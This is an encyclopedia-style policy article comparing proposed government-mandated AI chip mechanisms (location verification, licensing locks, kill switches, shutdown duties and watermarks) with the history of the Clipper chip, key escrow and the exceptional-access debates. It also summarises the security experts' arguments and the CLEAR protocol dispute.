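# Mandated AI safety mechanisms and the record of key escrow and exceptional access

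## Background: from the Clipper chip to rules for AI chips and AI content

Mandated AI safety mechanisms are technical functions that a government requires, or proposes to require, in AI systems or the chips that run them. They include checks on an exported chip's location, licences that a chip needs to run, switches that shut a system down, and hidden marks in AI-generated text and pictures. Critics compare them with older government schemes aimed at encrypted telephones and computers. The best known is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the United States government announced in 1993. It would have let officials with a court order decode the calls it protected. Clipper failed, and chipmakers, legislators and security engineers disagree about how relevant its failure and the record of similar schemes since are to the AI mechanisms.

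### Keys, escrow and wiretaps

Encryption scrambles a message so that outsiders cannot read it. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the 1990s dispute, describes it as combining readable content (the plaintext) with a secret value (the key) to produce ciphertext, which only someone with the correct key can turn back into plaintext. Until the 1970s, two people communicating this way needed the same secret key and had to find a safe way to share it beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid this. Each person has two linked keys. Anybody may use the public key to scramble a message, but only the private key can unscramble it. Key pairs of this kind also allow signatures, which played little part in the Clipper dispute but matter a great deal for AI chips. The holder of the private key signs a statement, and anybody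 with the public key can check that the signature is genuine.

Police who tap an encrypted line record only noise unless they have the key. Exceptional access is the general term for ways around that problem. The National Research Council, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, applied the term in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) wherever "an authorized party needs and can obtain the plaintext", including when employers open an absent employee's files or people have lost their own keys. The political fight has been over government-required capabilities that let an authorised third party reach a user's data or system without that user's cooperation. In the United States, officials would need a court order for calls and a subpoena or search warrant for stored records.

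Key escrow is one way to provide exceptional access. Designated agents store copies of decryption keys so that the authorities can obtain them. Under Clipper, the government would have split each chip's key in two and stored the halves with offices in the Departments of Commerce and the Treasury, which would release them on proof of a court order. Escrowed encryption can be strong. The National Research Council pointed out that the designers of every escrow scheme up to 1996 intended very strong protection against outsiders and none against the authorised party. The technical dispute is mainly about whether a working system can deliver both.

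Key recovery was the next version, later in the 1990s. Companies or other third parties, rather than government agencies, would keep the means to recover keys, and the US government offered to let firms export stronger encryption if they took part.

Lawful interception predates key escrow. A communications carrier taps a line under legal order, using equipment built for the purpose, and passes the call to the police. In the United States a judge authorises the tap under a 1968 statute usually called Title III. The National Research Council put the number of federal and state orders in the mid-1990s at about 1,000 a year, with about 2,500 conversations intercepted under each. The carrier does not need an escrowed key, because it copies calls as they pass through its switches.

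### From Clipper to the phone disputes

When the Clinton administration took office, encrypted telephones were about to reach ordinary buyers, and officials saw three options. They could do nothing and let wiretaps lose their value, promote weak encryption and leave businesses exposed, or promote strong encryption with escrowed keys. They chose escrow and hoped that a good escrowed product would also eliminate demand for unescrowed ones.

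The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. Its *Public Encryption Management* (1993) presented Clipper as a "voluntary program" that gave the police no new authority to listen in. When asked whether it would legally restrict stronger encryption if Clipper did not solve the problem, the administration deferred the question to a later policy review. Some officials already wanted such a law. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 report in which the FBI argued for prohibiting any cryptography the police could not decode in real time. No such law passed, and private buyers remained free to ignore the chip. Clipper was therefore never a legal mandate on the public, although some people cite it as a case against mandates.

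Congress enacted the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994. It requires telephone carriers to keep their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps. CALEA and the Clipper chip date from around the same time and were both meant to help the police, but they had very different outcomes.

Clipper failed within about three years, after the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in it in 1994 and hardly anyone outside government bought it. Supporters of key escrow kept promoting the idea, but by the summer of 1996 the term had drawn so much criticism that they switched to "key recovery", according to a course chronology from MIT OpenCourseWare (2005). Opponents had by then nicknamed one proposal "Clipper III". The Justice Department drafted a bill that year to create a key recovery infrastructure. The draft allowed access to keys without a warrant in many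 circumstances, according to *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, an archive kept by the privacy group EPIC.

The government used export rules to press companies to adopt key escrow. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption as a munition, and manufacturers who did not want to make two versions of a product often sold the weak, exportable one at home as well. In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, and his administration offered to relax the rules further for firms that would retain keys. It then dropped that condition too, announcing in September 1999 that it would end nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption. The new regulations followed in January 2000. Historians still disagree about what decided the matter. Jarvis and Martin, who interviewed participants, give most weight to the industry's warning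 that it would lose foreign markets because of escrow.

The dispute resumed in September 2014, when Apple announced that its phones would encrypt stored data by default. Google made a similar announcement within days. More companies were also offering end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys, so the company carrying the message cannot read it. James Comey, then director of the FBI, asked Congress to make companies preserve a means of access for police with a warrant. Apple contested a series of court orders to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016. In June 2020 three senators introduced the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, which could compel companies to help governments by breaking their own encryption, according to R Street's *What are the Crypto Wars?* (2021). The bill did not pass. One of its three sponsors, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, introduced the main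 AI chip bill five years later.

### AI chips and how a government might control them

AI accelerators are processors built to do many simple calculations in parallel, as training and running a large AI model requires. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. The United States has restricted exports of these advanced chips to China since 2022, to keep a technological lead and limit military uses of AI. The controls cover data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100 but not ordinary gaming hardware.

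Smugglers evade export controls by selling chips through shell companies in countries that the controls do not cover. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The estimate is uncertain, since the same model gives anything from tens of thousands to a million depending on the assumptions. Export authorities have had no reliable way of knowing where a chip goes once it has left the country, and most of the chip proposals are meant to fill this gap. They rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or attached to a chip that report on or limit how it is used.

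The basic building block is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by which a chip proves its identity or what software it is running. The manufacturer puts a private key inside each chip. A checking server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs the number together with a digest of its software, and the server checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has vouched for. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. Attestation depends on the private key staying secret, so the chip needs tamper resistance, which makes it hard to read or alter a device's secrets even for someone who physically has the device.

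Location verification checks whether an exported chip is somewhere its export authorisation allows, and it can build on attestation. In the version that several experts favour, servers at known locations time the chip's responses. No signal travels faster than light, so a response within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This estimate is coarse, but it is often precise enough to tell one country from another.

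A licensing lock goes further by stopping or slowing a chip unless the chip holds a valid signed licence, which the owner must usually renew. A kill switch lets someone other than the operator disable a chip or system remotely. The two can have the same effect in practice, since an authority can disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence, though this takes longer.

Signed licences and attestations depend on a root key, the secret key at the top of a system of trust. Its holder can produce signatures that every device will accept. A thief who copied a licensing system's root key could issue licences to smugglers. Security engineers worry about such keys, as they worried about Clipper's escrow databases, because each is a concentrated target, meaning a single key, server or interface whose compromise exposes many users at once.

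Other mechanisms act on AI systems and their output instead of on chips. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to keep the ability to shut them down fully, but the governor vetoed it. An open-weight model is hard to shut down fully because its trained parameters are published, so anyone can run and alter it. A watermark is a signal placed in AI-generated content so that a detector can recognise its origin. In text, the generating program can slightly favour certain words in a pattern that a reader will not notice but a detector can count. A signed label attached to the file serves the same purpose but is easier to remove.

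Governments took up these ideas quickly. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, directed the Commerce Department to look for ways to label AI-made content. In January 2024 RAND, a policy research institute, and CNAS published proposals for controls on the chip itself. RAND's included licensing a chip for a fixed amount of processing and limiting which other chips it could communicate with. In May 2025 Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on export-controlled chips. By August 2026 new laws in the European Union and California required AI companies to sign the media their systems produce, as AI Frontiers noted.

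By the end of 2026 the chip bill was close to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that the last of the congressional leaders whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to vote on. That same week Nvidia said it would require some overseas data-centre operators to use its location tool. The tool already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The next proposal may be a licensing lock. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the chip bill, plans legislation for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

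### Clipper's return in 2025

Clipper came back into the argument from three directions within a few months. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chip, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* recounts, while Congress was considering a bill to require tracking. The company answered both governments at once with NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which it published in English and Chinese and in which it called Clipper a policy and technical failure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, used the chip as its main precedent against the Chip Security Act. In August the Chinese state broadcaster did likewise in CGTN's *Will your next chip come with a tracker?*

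Neither Nvidia nor China is a neutral judge of the comparison, since Nvidia sells the chips and the bill is meant to keep them from China. CGTN also got the history wrong. It described a plan to put Clipper in all electronic devices, but the government had asked makers of encrypting communications equipment to adopt the chip voluntarily. Supporters of the bill reject the comparison. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites wording in the bill that bars anyone from interpreting it as requiring the backdoors and kill switches that Nvidia objects to.

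The critics make four objections. First, an access or control mechanism adds complexity, which introduces more faults and uses power and processing. Second, it creates concentrated targets, which NVIDIA calls "single points of failure". Third, they expect customers who know that a foreign government has access to or control over the product to lose trust in it and look for another supplier. Fourth, they expect the people the mechanism is aimed at to fake its signals, remove it or buy something that lacks it, so that its burdens fall mainly on those who obey.

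### What could settle the argument

Five kinds of evidence bear on these empirical claims, and none is enough alone. In threat analyses, security specialists work out from a design how it could be broken. They can identify a danger, such as a leak from a key store, before anyone has built the system, but they cannot tell from the design how often such leaks happen. Attack experiments provide firmer evidence. When a researcher defeats a chip or strips a watermark in the laboratory, that proves the product can be broken at that cost and with that equipment. A better design may not share the weakness, though, and a laboratory success does not prove that a smuggler would go to the trouble of attempting the attack.

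Compromises of deployed systems resolve that last doubt, since real intruders chose the target and got in. But only discovered break-ins enter the record, and nobody keeps a matching list of interception systems and root keys that have stayed safe. Market behaviour shows whether buyers leave when a product has a government mechanism built in, though price may also have influenced those who left. Legislative history is the best evidence on function creep, the extension of a mechanism or mandate beyond its original purpose. It shows which powers grew after enactment and by what steps, but the cases are few, and most of them concern telephones.

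## Which mandated AI mechanisms amount to exceptional access

The record of Clipper and CALEA counts against an AI mechanism only to the extent that the mechanism resembles them. Critics often treat location checks, chip licences and kill switches as one thing, and supporters usually defend the mildest of them. The definition of exceptional access helps to distinguish them. A mandated mechanism is exceptional access if it lets an outsider read the user's data, or stop or alter the user's system, without the user's cooperation.

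A fourth question, which concerns risk more than definition, is whether the mechanism depends on a standing secret or credential outside the user's control, such as an escrowed key or a login to a phone company's wiretap equipment. Anyone who steals one gains the power it gives its holder.

| Mechanism | Can an outsider read the user's data? | Can an outsider stop or alter the system? | Without the user's cooperation? | Secret or credential outside the user's control? | Exceptional access? |
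|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Yes, calls | No | Yes | Yes, the two escrowed key halves | Yes |
| Key recovery | Yes | No | Usually | Yes, the keys that recovery agents keep | Yes |
| CALEA | Yes, calls | No | Yes, the carrier does it | Yes, access to the carrier's wiretap equipment | Yes |
| Ping-based location verification | No, only a rough location | No | No, the owner can leave a ping unanswered | Yes, the manufacturer's keys, which only vouch for the chip | No |
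| On-site audits | Only what inspectors see | No | No | No | No |
| Licensing lock | No | Yes, when the licence runs out | Yes | Yes, the key that signs licences | Yes, for stopping |
| Remote kill switch | No | Yes, at once | Yes | Yes, the key that signs the command | Yes, for stopping |
| Developer's duty to be able to shut down its own model | No | No, the developer stops its own system | No, officials need the developer | No, the developer holds the credentials | No |
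| Watermarks | No | Only by marking the output | Depends on who runs the model | Sometimes a detection key | No |

The telephone-era schemes let officials read communications but not switch anything off. CALEA does not oblige carriers to decrypt what customers have encrypted themselves. Key recovery worked like Clipper, but with different parties holding the keys. A large firm that kept its own keys was an exception, because the police would have had to go to the firm, which would then have known about the search even if the employee under suspicion did not. Clipper does not fully meet the definition, because nobody had to buy the chip, but it belongs with the others because the chip was available only with the access built in.

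None of the AI mechanisms reveals what a user writes or computes. Like Clipper, the strictest ones give someone other than the user a power protected by a secret, but it is the power to stop the machine rather than to listen in. A wiretap breach permanently exposes private conversations, while an owner can usually restart a stopped chip once the fault is fixed, although the interruption may have done serious damage by then.

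### How a licensing lock works

RAND and CNAS each proposed licensing locks in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) described a security module, a small dedicated processor on the chip, that would stop the chip from working without an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS compared this to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Three months later, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned the two outlines into a design that might run on existing chips after a software update.

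In Petrie's design, a licence is a small file that identifies one chip, carries a serial number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. His example allows 10^15 cycles, which is about a week of continuous use at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre accelerator. The regulator signs the file with its private key.

When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, carries the manufacturer's signature. The regulator's public key is part of that firmware, so the owner cannot substitute another. The chip then searches its memory for a licence. The licence must name this chip, have a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used before, and carry a signature that matches the regulator's public key. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and will not run computations.

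If a licence passes, the chip records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a usage counter. The counter decreases with every clock cycle, and at zero the chip halts and checks for another licence. Switching off the power erases any remaining allowance.

To renew a license, the owner sends the chips' identification numbers to the regulator, through a web portal or by email, and loads the signed files the regulator returns. The chips never have to connect to the internet, so the literature calls this offline licensing. When a license expires, Petrie's chip stops working altogether. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty such mechanisms, a chip in RAND's design would instead drop to 1% of its performance.

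Intel's On Demand scheme is a partial commercial precedent. Intel sold server processors with some features locked until the customer paid for a licence. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* reports that customers complained of paying twice for circuits already inside the processor, and that Intel archived the supporting code in November 2025. The scheme shows that a chipmaker can build such a lock, but it is a weaker guide to how buyers would respond to a regulator's licence, because Intel's customers were paying for extra features they could do without.

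### Is a licensing lock a kill switch?

The CNAS working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) states that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability". It does not advocate such a capability, and it names Clipper as a design to avoid. The paper is right about timing, because an official cannot remotely shut down a chip that still has allowance on its counter. But the official can decline to renew the license, which Petrie counts as a benefit in case someone discovers a dangerous capability.

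How long that takes depends on the size of the licence. With weekly licences, the authority needs at most a week, unless the owner has stockpiled some. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. But limited memory on the chip favours longer licences. The safest place to record used serial numbers is memory that the chip can write only once, and a current chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 bits and a working life of five years would need licences lasting 18 days on average. For chips with no secure memory to spare, Petrie suggests requiring authorisation every time the chip starts. An owner would then need a regulator's signature after every power cut, which is much closer to a kill switch.

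A licensing lock is exceptional access, though a slow and fairly predictable form of it. It also lets outsiders alter the chip. CNAS wants the security module to reject outdated firmware so that users must install security fixes. That is good practice against hackers, but it also lets whoever signs the firmware change how the chip behaves, and the owner cannot refuse the change.

A stolen kill-switch key would be more dangerous than a stolen licence-signing key. The thief could use a kill-switch key to send shutdown commands to other people's chips, whereas a licence-signing key would mostly let them produce licences to keep smuggled chips running. That would defeat the purpose of the scheme but leave honest owners unharmed. Petrie's numbering rule creates one exception, because a thief who got a forged licence with the highest possible serial number onto an honest owner's chip would make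 it reject every genuine licence afterwards. To address leaked keys, Petrie proposes requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group.

### Shutdown duties for developers, and watermarks

California's SB 1047 is the best-known attempt to require a shutdown capability for AI models. Before training a model at a cost of more than $100 million, a developer would have had to put in place the means to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as halting training and all copies of the model and its derivatives under the developer's control, but not copies on other people's computers. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

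This is not exceptional access, because the developer runs the servers and the state would have had no switch of its own. Customers would have lost a service, but they had only ever reached the model through the developer.

A less famous clause of SB 1047 comes closer to exceptional access. It would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. The provider could then stop the customer's own system without asking the customer. Cloud companies already have this power. Ansari reports that they routinely suspend accounts and restrict access to accelerators, so the clause would mostly have turned a commercial practice into a legal duty.

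Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and a year later signed a successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but omits the full-shutdown requirement. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does require makers of high-risk systems to give overseers a stop button or similar way to interrupt them. Because these overseers work for the organisation that uses the system, this requirement is close to the opposite of exceptional access.

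Watermarks resemble Clipper even less. A developer that hosts its own model can mark the output without customers' agreement, so customers lose a little control over what they receive. But the mark doesn't let anyone read their files or stop their work. Some watermarks depend on a secret detection key, and someone who stole it could forge or remove marks. With an open-weight model, the user runs the program, so the watermark works only if the user leaves it on.

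### Where Nvidia and its opponents are each right

The two sides in the chip dispute have mostly been arguing about different mechanisms. In Nvidia's August 2025 post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argues against controls that could disable a processor remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. He does not discuss location checks. Reber says good security has several layers so that no single weakness can bring down a system, and that a kill switch would add such a weakness. He also rejects the comparison with "find my phone" and remote wiping, because the phone's owner chooses and operates those features. He likens a switch in a processor to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

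Reber's distinction holds against kill switches and licensing locks, because the owner cannot turn either of them off and both depend on somebody else's key. His suggestion that processors currently have no such single points is harder to accept. Nvidia's H100 checks its firmware's signature before it starts, and Petrie points out that anyone who stole a manufacturer's signing key could pass off altered firmware as genuine. Every owner of such a chip already relies on the manufacturer to guard one key, and a licensing lock would add a second, held by a regulator. Nvidia also built limits on cryptocurrency mining into some of its products in 2021, but these were not exceptional access, because no outsider could operate them after the sale.

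NVIDIA opens the post with a list of places that use its processors, including CT scanners and air-traffic radar. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly worries that a shutdown could endanger lives where a hospital or utility has no fallback. The risk depends on which chips carry the mechanism. CNAS would put it mainly on the specialised data-centre chips that export controls cover. Most scanners would then be unaffected, but a hospital whose software runs in one of those data centres would still be exposed.

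The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends only location checks. The Fund estimates that timing a chip's replies can locate it to within about 50 miles. The software that sends the replies cannot read what the chip is computing or slow it down, and a chip moved to another country keeps working. The exporting company, not the government, receives the results, and it alerts officials if it finds credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Fund adds that data-centre operators already track each processor's power use and temperature with tools that Nvidia promotes, and that power readings can reveal when a company is training a model.

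The Fund is right about this mechanism. An owner can disconnect the chip from the network, though doing so might lead to an awkward inspection or trouble buying more chips. Clipper's users had no such choice, because every call they made carried the means of decrypting it. Facilities that keep their computers off the internet could use on-site audits instead, which require someone to let the inspector in. Ansari considers inspections feasible today but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring.

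The Fund overstates parts of its case. It quotes Nvidia as conceding that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the word "optional", which comes immediately before that phrase in Nvidia's sentence. A feature that the law requires is not optional in the sense Reber meant. The Fund also claims that the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches, but the clause it cites only rules out reading the Act as requiring them. Location is also information about the user. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that hackers who broke into the mechanism could locate the chips in sensitive government and military systems. A radius of 50 miles limits what they would learn, though it might still reveal that a country hosts a facility it has not announced.

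The Fund gives three reasons why location checks differ from Clipper. Much the most important is that a location check does not read any content, whereas Clipper was designed to make private calls readable. The second is that location checks need no new hardware, which matters less because a legal duty can make software as hard to avoid as a circuit. The Fund also contrasts an open process with a classified programme. Clipper's encryption algorithm was secret, but the White House announced the programme publicly.

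### Location checks that can stop a chip

A location check becomes exceptional access when failing it stops or slows the chip. In a version that CNAS describes in an endnote, the chip sends a signal to a server, times the answer, and slows itself down if it cannot confirm that it is outside a restricted region. Ansari calls a similar arrangement region locking. No official has to order the slowdown, but whoever runs the servers could slow every chip that relies on them by switching them off. CNAS cautions that this version would need much stronger protection against tampering than a plain location check, because the owner would have both the chip and a reason to interfere with it.

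Pairing a location check with a licence has the same effect. CNAS suggested in January 2024 that operating licences would be useful against a user who refuses a legally required check. An owner can ignore an ordinary location request, but not for long if their next licence depends on answering it.

Supporters of chip controls have themselves openly proposed this combination. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reliable location reports could let authorities find smuggled chips and deactivate them in countries under export controls. One of the paper's lead authors works at the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister organisation. Bill Foster had the same pairing in mind well before his present plan for a licensing bill. In May 2025 he was preparing legislation to track exported chips and to prevent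 them from starting up without a proper licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Reuters noted that the second part would be technically harder, but Foster thought it was time to start discussing both.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy goes too far when it writes that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch under the Chip Security Act. The Senate version, as introduced, directed two departments to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips, and that study would not itself require manufacturers to install anything.

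Limits on how chips connect are another borderline case. Training a large model takes thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed, so CNAS proposes capping how many can do so together. A cap fixed at the factory would be a property of the product, like a car's top speed. But CNAS wants the exporter to be able to update the cap after the sale, to keep pace with changes in how developers train models. The exporter could then tighten the cap on a cluster that a customer had already bought and built.

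## The security experts' argument against exceptional access, and how far it applies to AI

Two of the critics' objections to AI chip controls, added complexity and concentrated targets, go back to a pair of papers by overlapping groups of cryptographers and computer scientists. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) examined the schemes that followed Clipper. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) returned to the subject after James Comey and the British prime minister, David Cameron, called for access to encrypted phones and messages. Both groups included Whitfield Diffie, co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper.

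Both groups asked what governments wanted from any such scheme and worked out what could go wrong, rather than attacking a working product. In 1997 the US government wanted access without the user's knowledge, within two hours, at any time of day, to both phone calls and stored files, in products used worldwide. Any system that did this would need a highly sensitive secret that somebody had to keep safe for years but be able to use at short notice. The 1997 group thought it made little difference whether a government or a company held the secret, or whether several agents each held a part. In 2015 the FBI had published no detailed requirements, so the 2015 group worked from its own reading of what officials wanted.

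Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Exceptional access conflicts with good security practice, such as destroying keys after use.
2. It adds features that interact with the rest of the system, which multiplies flaws.
3. It requires stored credentials that attract attackers, because one theft can expose many users.
4. Once one government has access, others will demand it too, which makes the first three problems worse.
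5. A mandate would therefore make everybody less secure, and legislators should reject it unless its advocates produce a detailed design that answers these points.

### Why the experts expect access to weaken security

The good practice in the first premise is mainly forward secrecy. A system with forward secrecy creates a new key for each conversation and deletes it afterwards, so an intruder can read only what passes between the break-in and its discovery. Escrow removes this protection. In a common design, each message carries a copy of its own key, encrypted with the escrow agent's public key. Anyone who later steals the agent's private key can read every message they have recorded, however old.

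In 2015 Abelson and colleagues raised another problem, which had grown since the 1990s. Many systems now use one key both to hide a message and to prove that it came unaltered from the right sender. An official or thief who obtained that key could forge messages as well as read them. Going back to separate keys would double the computing work and give programmers new chances to make mistakes.

The complexity premise covers both the software and the administration of requests. For each request, a recovery centre would have to check the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates covered, then recover the key, send it securely and keep a record. In 1997 the United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might request keys, and more than 800 encryption products were on sale worldwide. A thief who stole an officer's signing key could use it to request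 other people's keys. Abelson and colleagues treated Clipper as a warning, because outsiders found weaknesses in it even though the National Security Agency had designed it. By 2015 they expected that hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build access into their products. Officials would normally use that access in secret, which makes testing harder.

Engineers usually protect their most valuable keys by storing them offline or splitting them among several people. Both precautions are difficult to maintain when police need data quickly. By the 1997 estimate, splitting a key at least doubles costs for the agents who hold it, and they still have to reassemble the key somewhere, which gives attackers another target.

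*Keys Under Doormats* (2015) suggested that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. It is unclear whether a British company whose messaging app has users in China would have to give the Chinese police access. German and French companies might not buy a system that let the US government read their data when they could buy a local one that did not. One country's police would also be unable to use their keys on a foreign traveller's phone, though such phones are often the ones that matter in terrorism cases.

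The first four premises make a persuasive case that exceptional access weakens security, but the 2015 group did not claim that every spare key is a disaster. Many companies keep copies of the encryption keys to their employees' laptops, and the group accepted that this works "tolerably well" in a well-regulated industry within one country. They objected to providing access secretly, for thousands of agencies, across every product and legal system. They compared this to requiring that ground controllers be able to fly every aircraft, which would help in a hijacking but would be so complex and risky that nobody takes the idea seriously.

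The conclusion also depends on which side bears the burden of proof. A 1998 edition of the earlier paper, quoted in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*, says advocates must show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Someone who gave more weight to unsolved crimes could accept all four premises and still place the burden on opponents.

### Three expert committees weigh the costs

In 1996 the National Research Council weighed the two sides and concluded that, on balance, the advantages of more widespread cryptography outweighed the disadvantages. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) quotes this conclusion to support its argument. But the conclusion is about encryption in general, and a supporter of escrow could agree with it, since escrow was meant to let people have strong encryption.

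The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) accepted that exceptional access necessarily weakens security to some degree and that doing without it necessarily hampers investigations to some degree. It gave policymakers eight questions to ask about any proposal, covering its effectiveness, security, effect on civil liberties, effect on commerce, cost, consistency with existing law, international consequences and oversight.

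The committee admitted that the added security risk is hard to quantify, which is the main weakness of arguing from threat models. It could only speculate about how many criminals would switch to software without the access feature, or how many foreign customers would leave.

The benefits are nearly as hard to measure. The FBI's laboratories examined 6,814 mobile devices in the 2016 fiscal year, according to testimony to the National Academies committee. Of these, 2,095 had passcodes, and the FBI could not open 885, or 13% of all those examined. Judges authorised 3,168 state and federal wiretaps in 2016, and officials met encryption they could not break in 101 of them. The true number may be higher, because telephone companies' figures suggest that the courts count fewer than half of all wiretaps, and police may not apply for a tap if they expect encryption. But nobody had recorded how often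 investigators blocked by encryption solved the case some other way. Officials' predictions have a poor record too. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible within three years, and this did not happen.

*Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019) appeared a year after the National Academies' report. It came from a working group that the Carnegie Endowment and Princeton University convened to seek common ground. The members included a former general counsel of the FBI, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, and Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest, who had both co-written the 2015 paper. The group agreed that developers can design systems with access for a third party, as makers of business disk encryption already do, but its members disagreed significantly about whether the law should require it.

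The group's most useful step was to separate data stored on phones from live communications. It found more agreement about phones and recommended starting there, but did not endorse any scheme. In *More on Law Enforcement Backdoor Demands*, Schneier, who co-authored both the 1997 and 2015 papers, took the group's main message to be that a back door into phones should not also open communications systems.

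The first premise is weaker for phones, because forward secrecy protects messages in transit, whereas a locked phone holds photographs and records its owner has chosen to keep. The other premises still apply, since the manufacturer would have to guard a key and answer requests from police forces in many countries.

### Ray Ozzie's proposal

Ray Ozzie, a former chief technical officer of Microsoft, tried to supply the sort of concrete design that "Keys Under Doormats" had called for in 2015. His proposal, Clear, applied only to locked devices. Steven Levy described it in a 2018 *Wired* article, which Columbia Engineering reprinted.

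When first activated, a phone creates an extra PIN, encrypts it with the manufacturer's public key and stores the result. Police who have the phone and a warrant can make the phone display the encrypted PIN, which they then send to the manufacturer. Trusted employees enter a vault, decrypt the PIN with the private key and send it back. The PIN unlocks only that phone. Unlocking it causes a chip inside to destroy itself, which preserves the contents as evidence and prevents the phone from being used for secret long-term surveillance.

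Ozzie argued that manufacturers already guard keys whose theft would be catastrophic. iPhones install any update that carries Apple's signature, so anyone who stole the signing key could attack huge numbers of users. If Apple can protect that key, he reasoned, it can protect another one in the same way. Landau replied that a company uses a signing key rarely but would use an access key often. Ozzie answered that technology firms already manage keys at scale, as Apple does when it verifies thousands of app developers.

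A more damaging reply came from the cryptographer Eran Tromer, who found a flaw while Ozzie was presenting the scheme at Columbia University in January 2018. *Eran Tromer's Attack on Ray Ozzie's CLEAR Protocol* (2018) explains how a thief could use the police to open a stolen phone. The thief copies the phone's encrypted PIN onto an altered decoy phone and leaves the decoy at a staged crime scene. The police find it, get a warrant, obtain the PIN from the manufacturer and enter it into the decoy. The decoy transmits the PIN to the thief, who opens the stolen phone. The thief has to repeat this for every victim, so the attack does not work on a large scale.

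Ozzie conceded the flaw but thought he could fix it. Tromer thought it plausible that better authentication, together with tamper-resistant hardware or measurements of communication delay, would stop the attack, though it would make the system more expensive and fragile. Ozzie had earlier shown the design to a small group that included experienced cryptographers, and none of them had noticed the problem. This is good evidence for the complexity premise, and a reason not to treat an expert review that finds nothing as proof of safety.

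Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework*, assessed the scheme against seven of the committee's eight questions, omitting the one on oversight. They found that an owner could defeat it by downloading an app that encrypts the data again. They also expected other countries to demand unlocking centres on their own territory, each of which would be another target for attackers. But they said most of the questions could not be answered, because CLEAR was still "a sketch of an idea". They thought a safe version was possible but not plausible, and concluded that it would be foolish to legislate on that basis.

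Ozzie showed that "it cannot be done" is too strong if it means no company could ever guard such a key. His critics showed that guarding the key was only part of the task. He had few answers about foreign governments and said he was not offering a complete legal and technical framework.

### The first two premises applied to AI

The AI mechanisms have no old messages to expose. Someone who stole a chip's private key could fake its replies to a location check, but neither that key nor a stolen licence-signing key would reveal anything about the work the chip had done.

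Abelson and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 1997, when they compared key recovery agents with certification authorities, which vouch for other people's public keys. A thief who steals a certification authority's secret key can forge certificates but does no other direct damage, while a thief who robs a recovery agent may obtain every customer's secrets. A manufacturer that vouches for chips, or a regulator that licenses them, is much more like the certification authority. Forged firmware would still be serious, but chip owners already run that risk.

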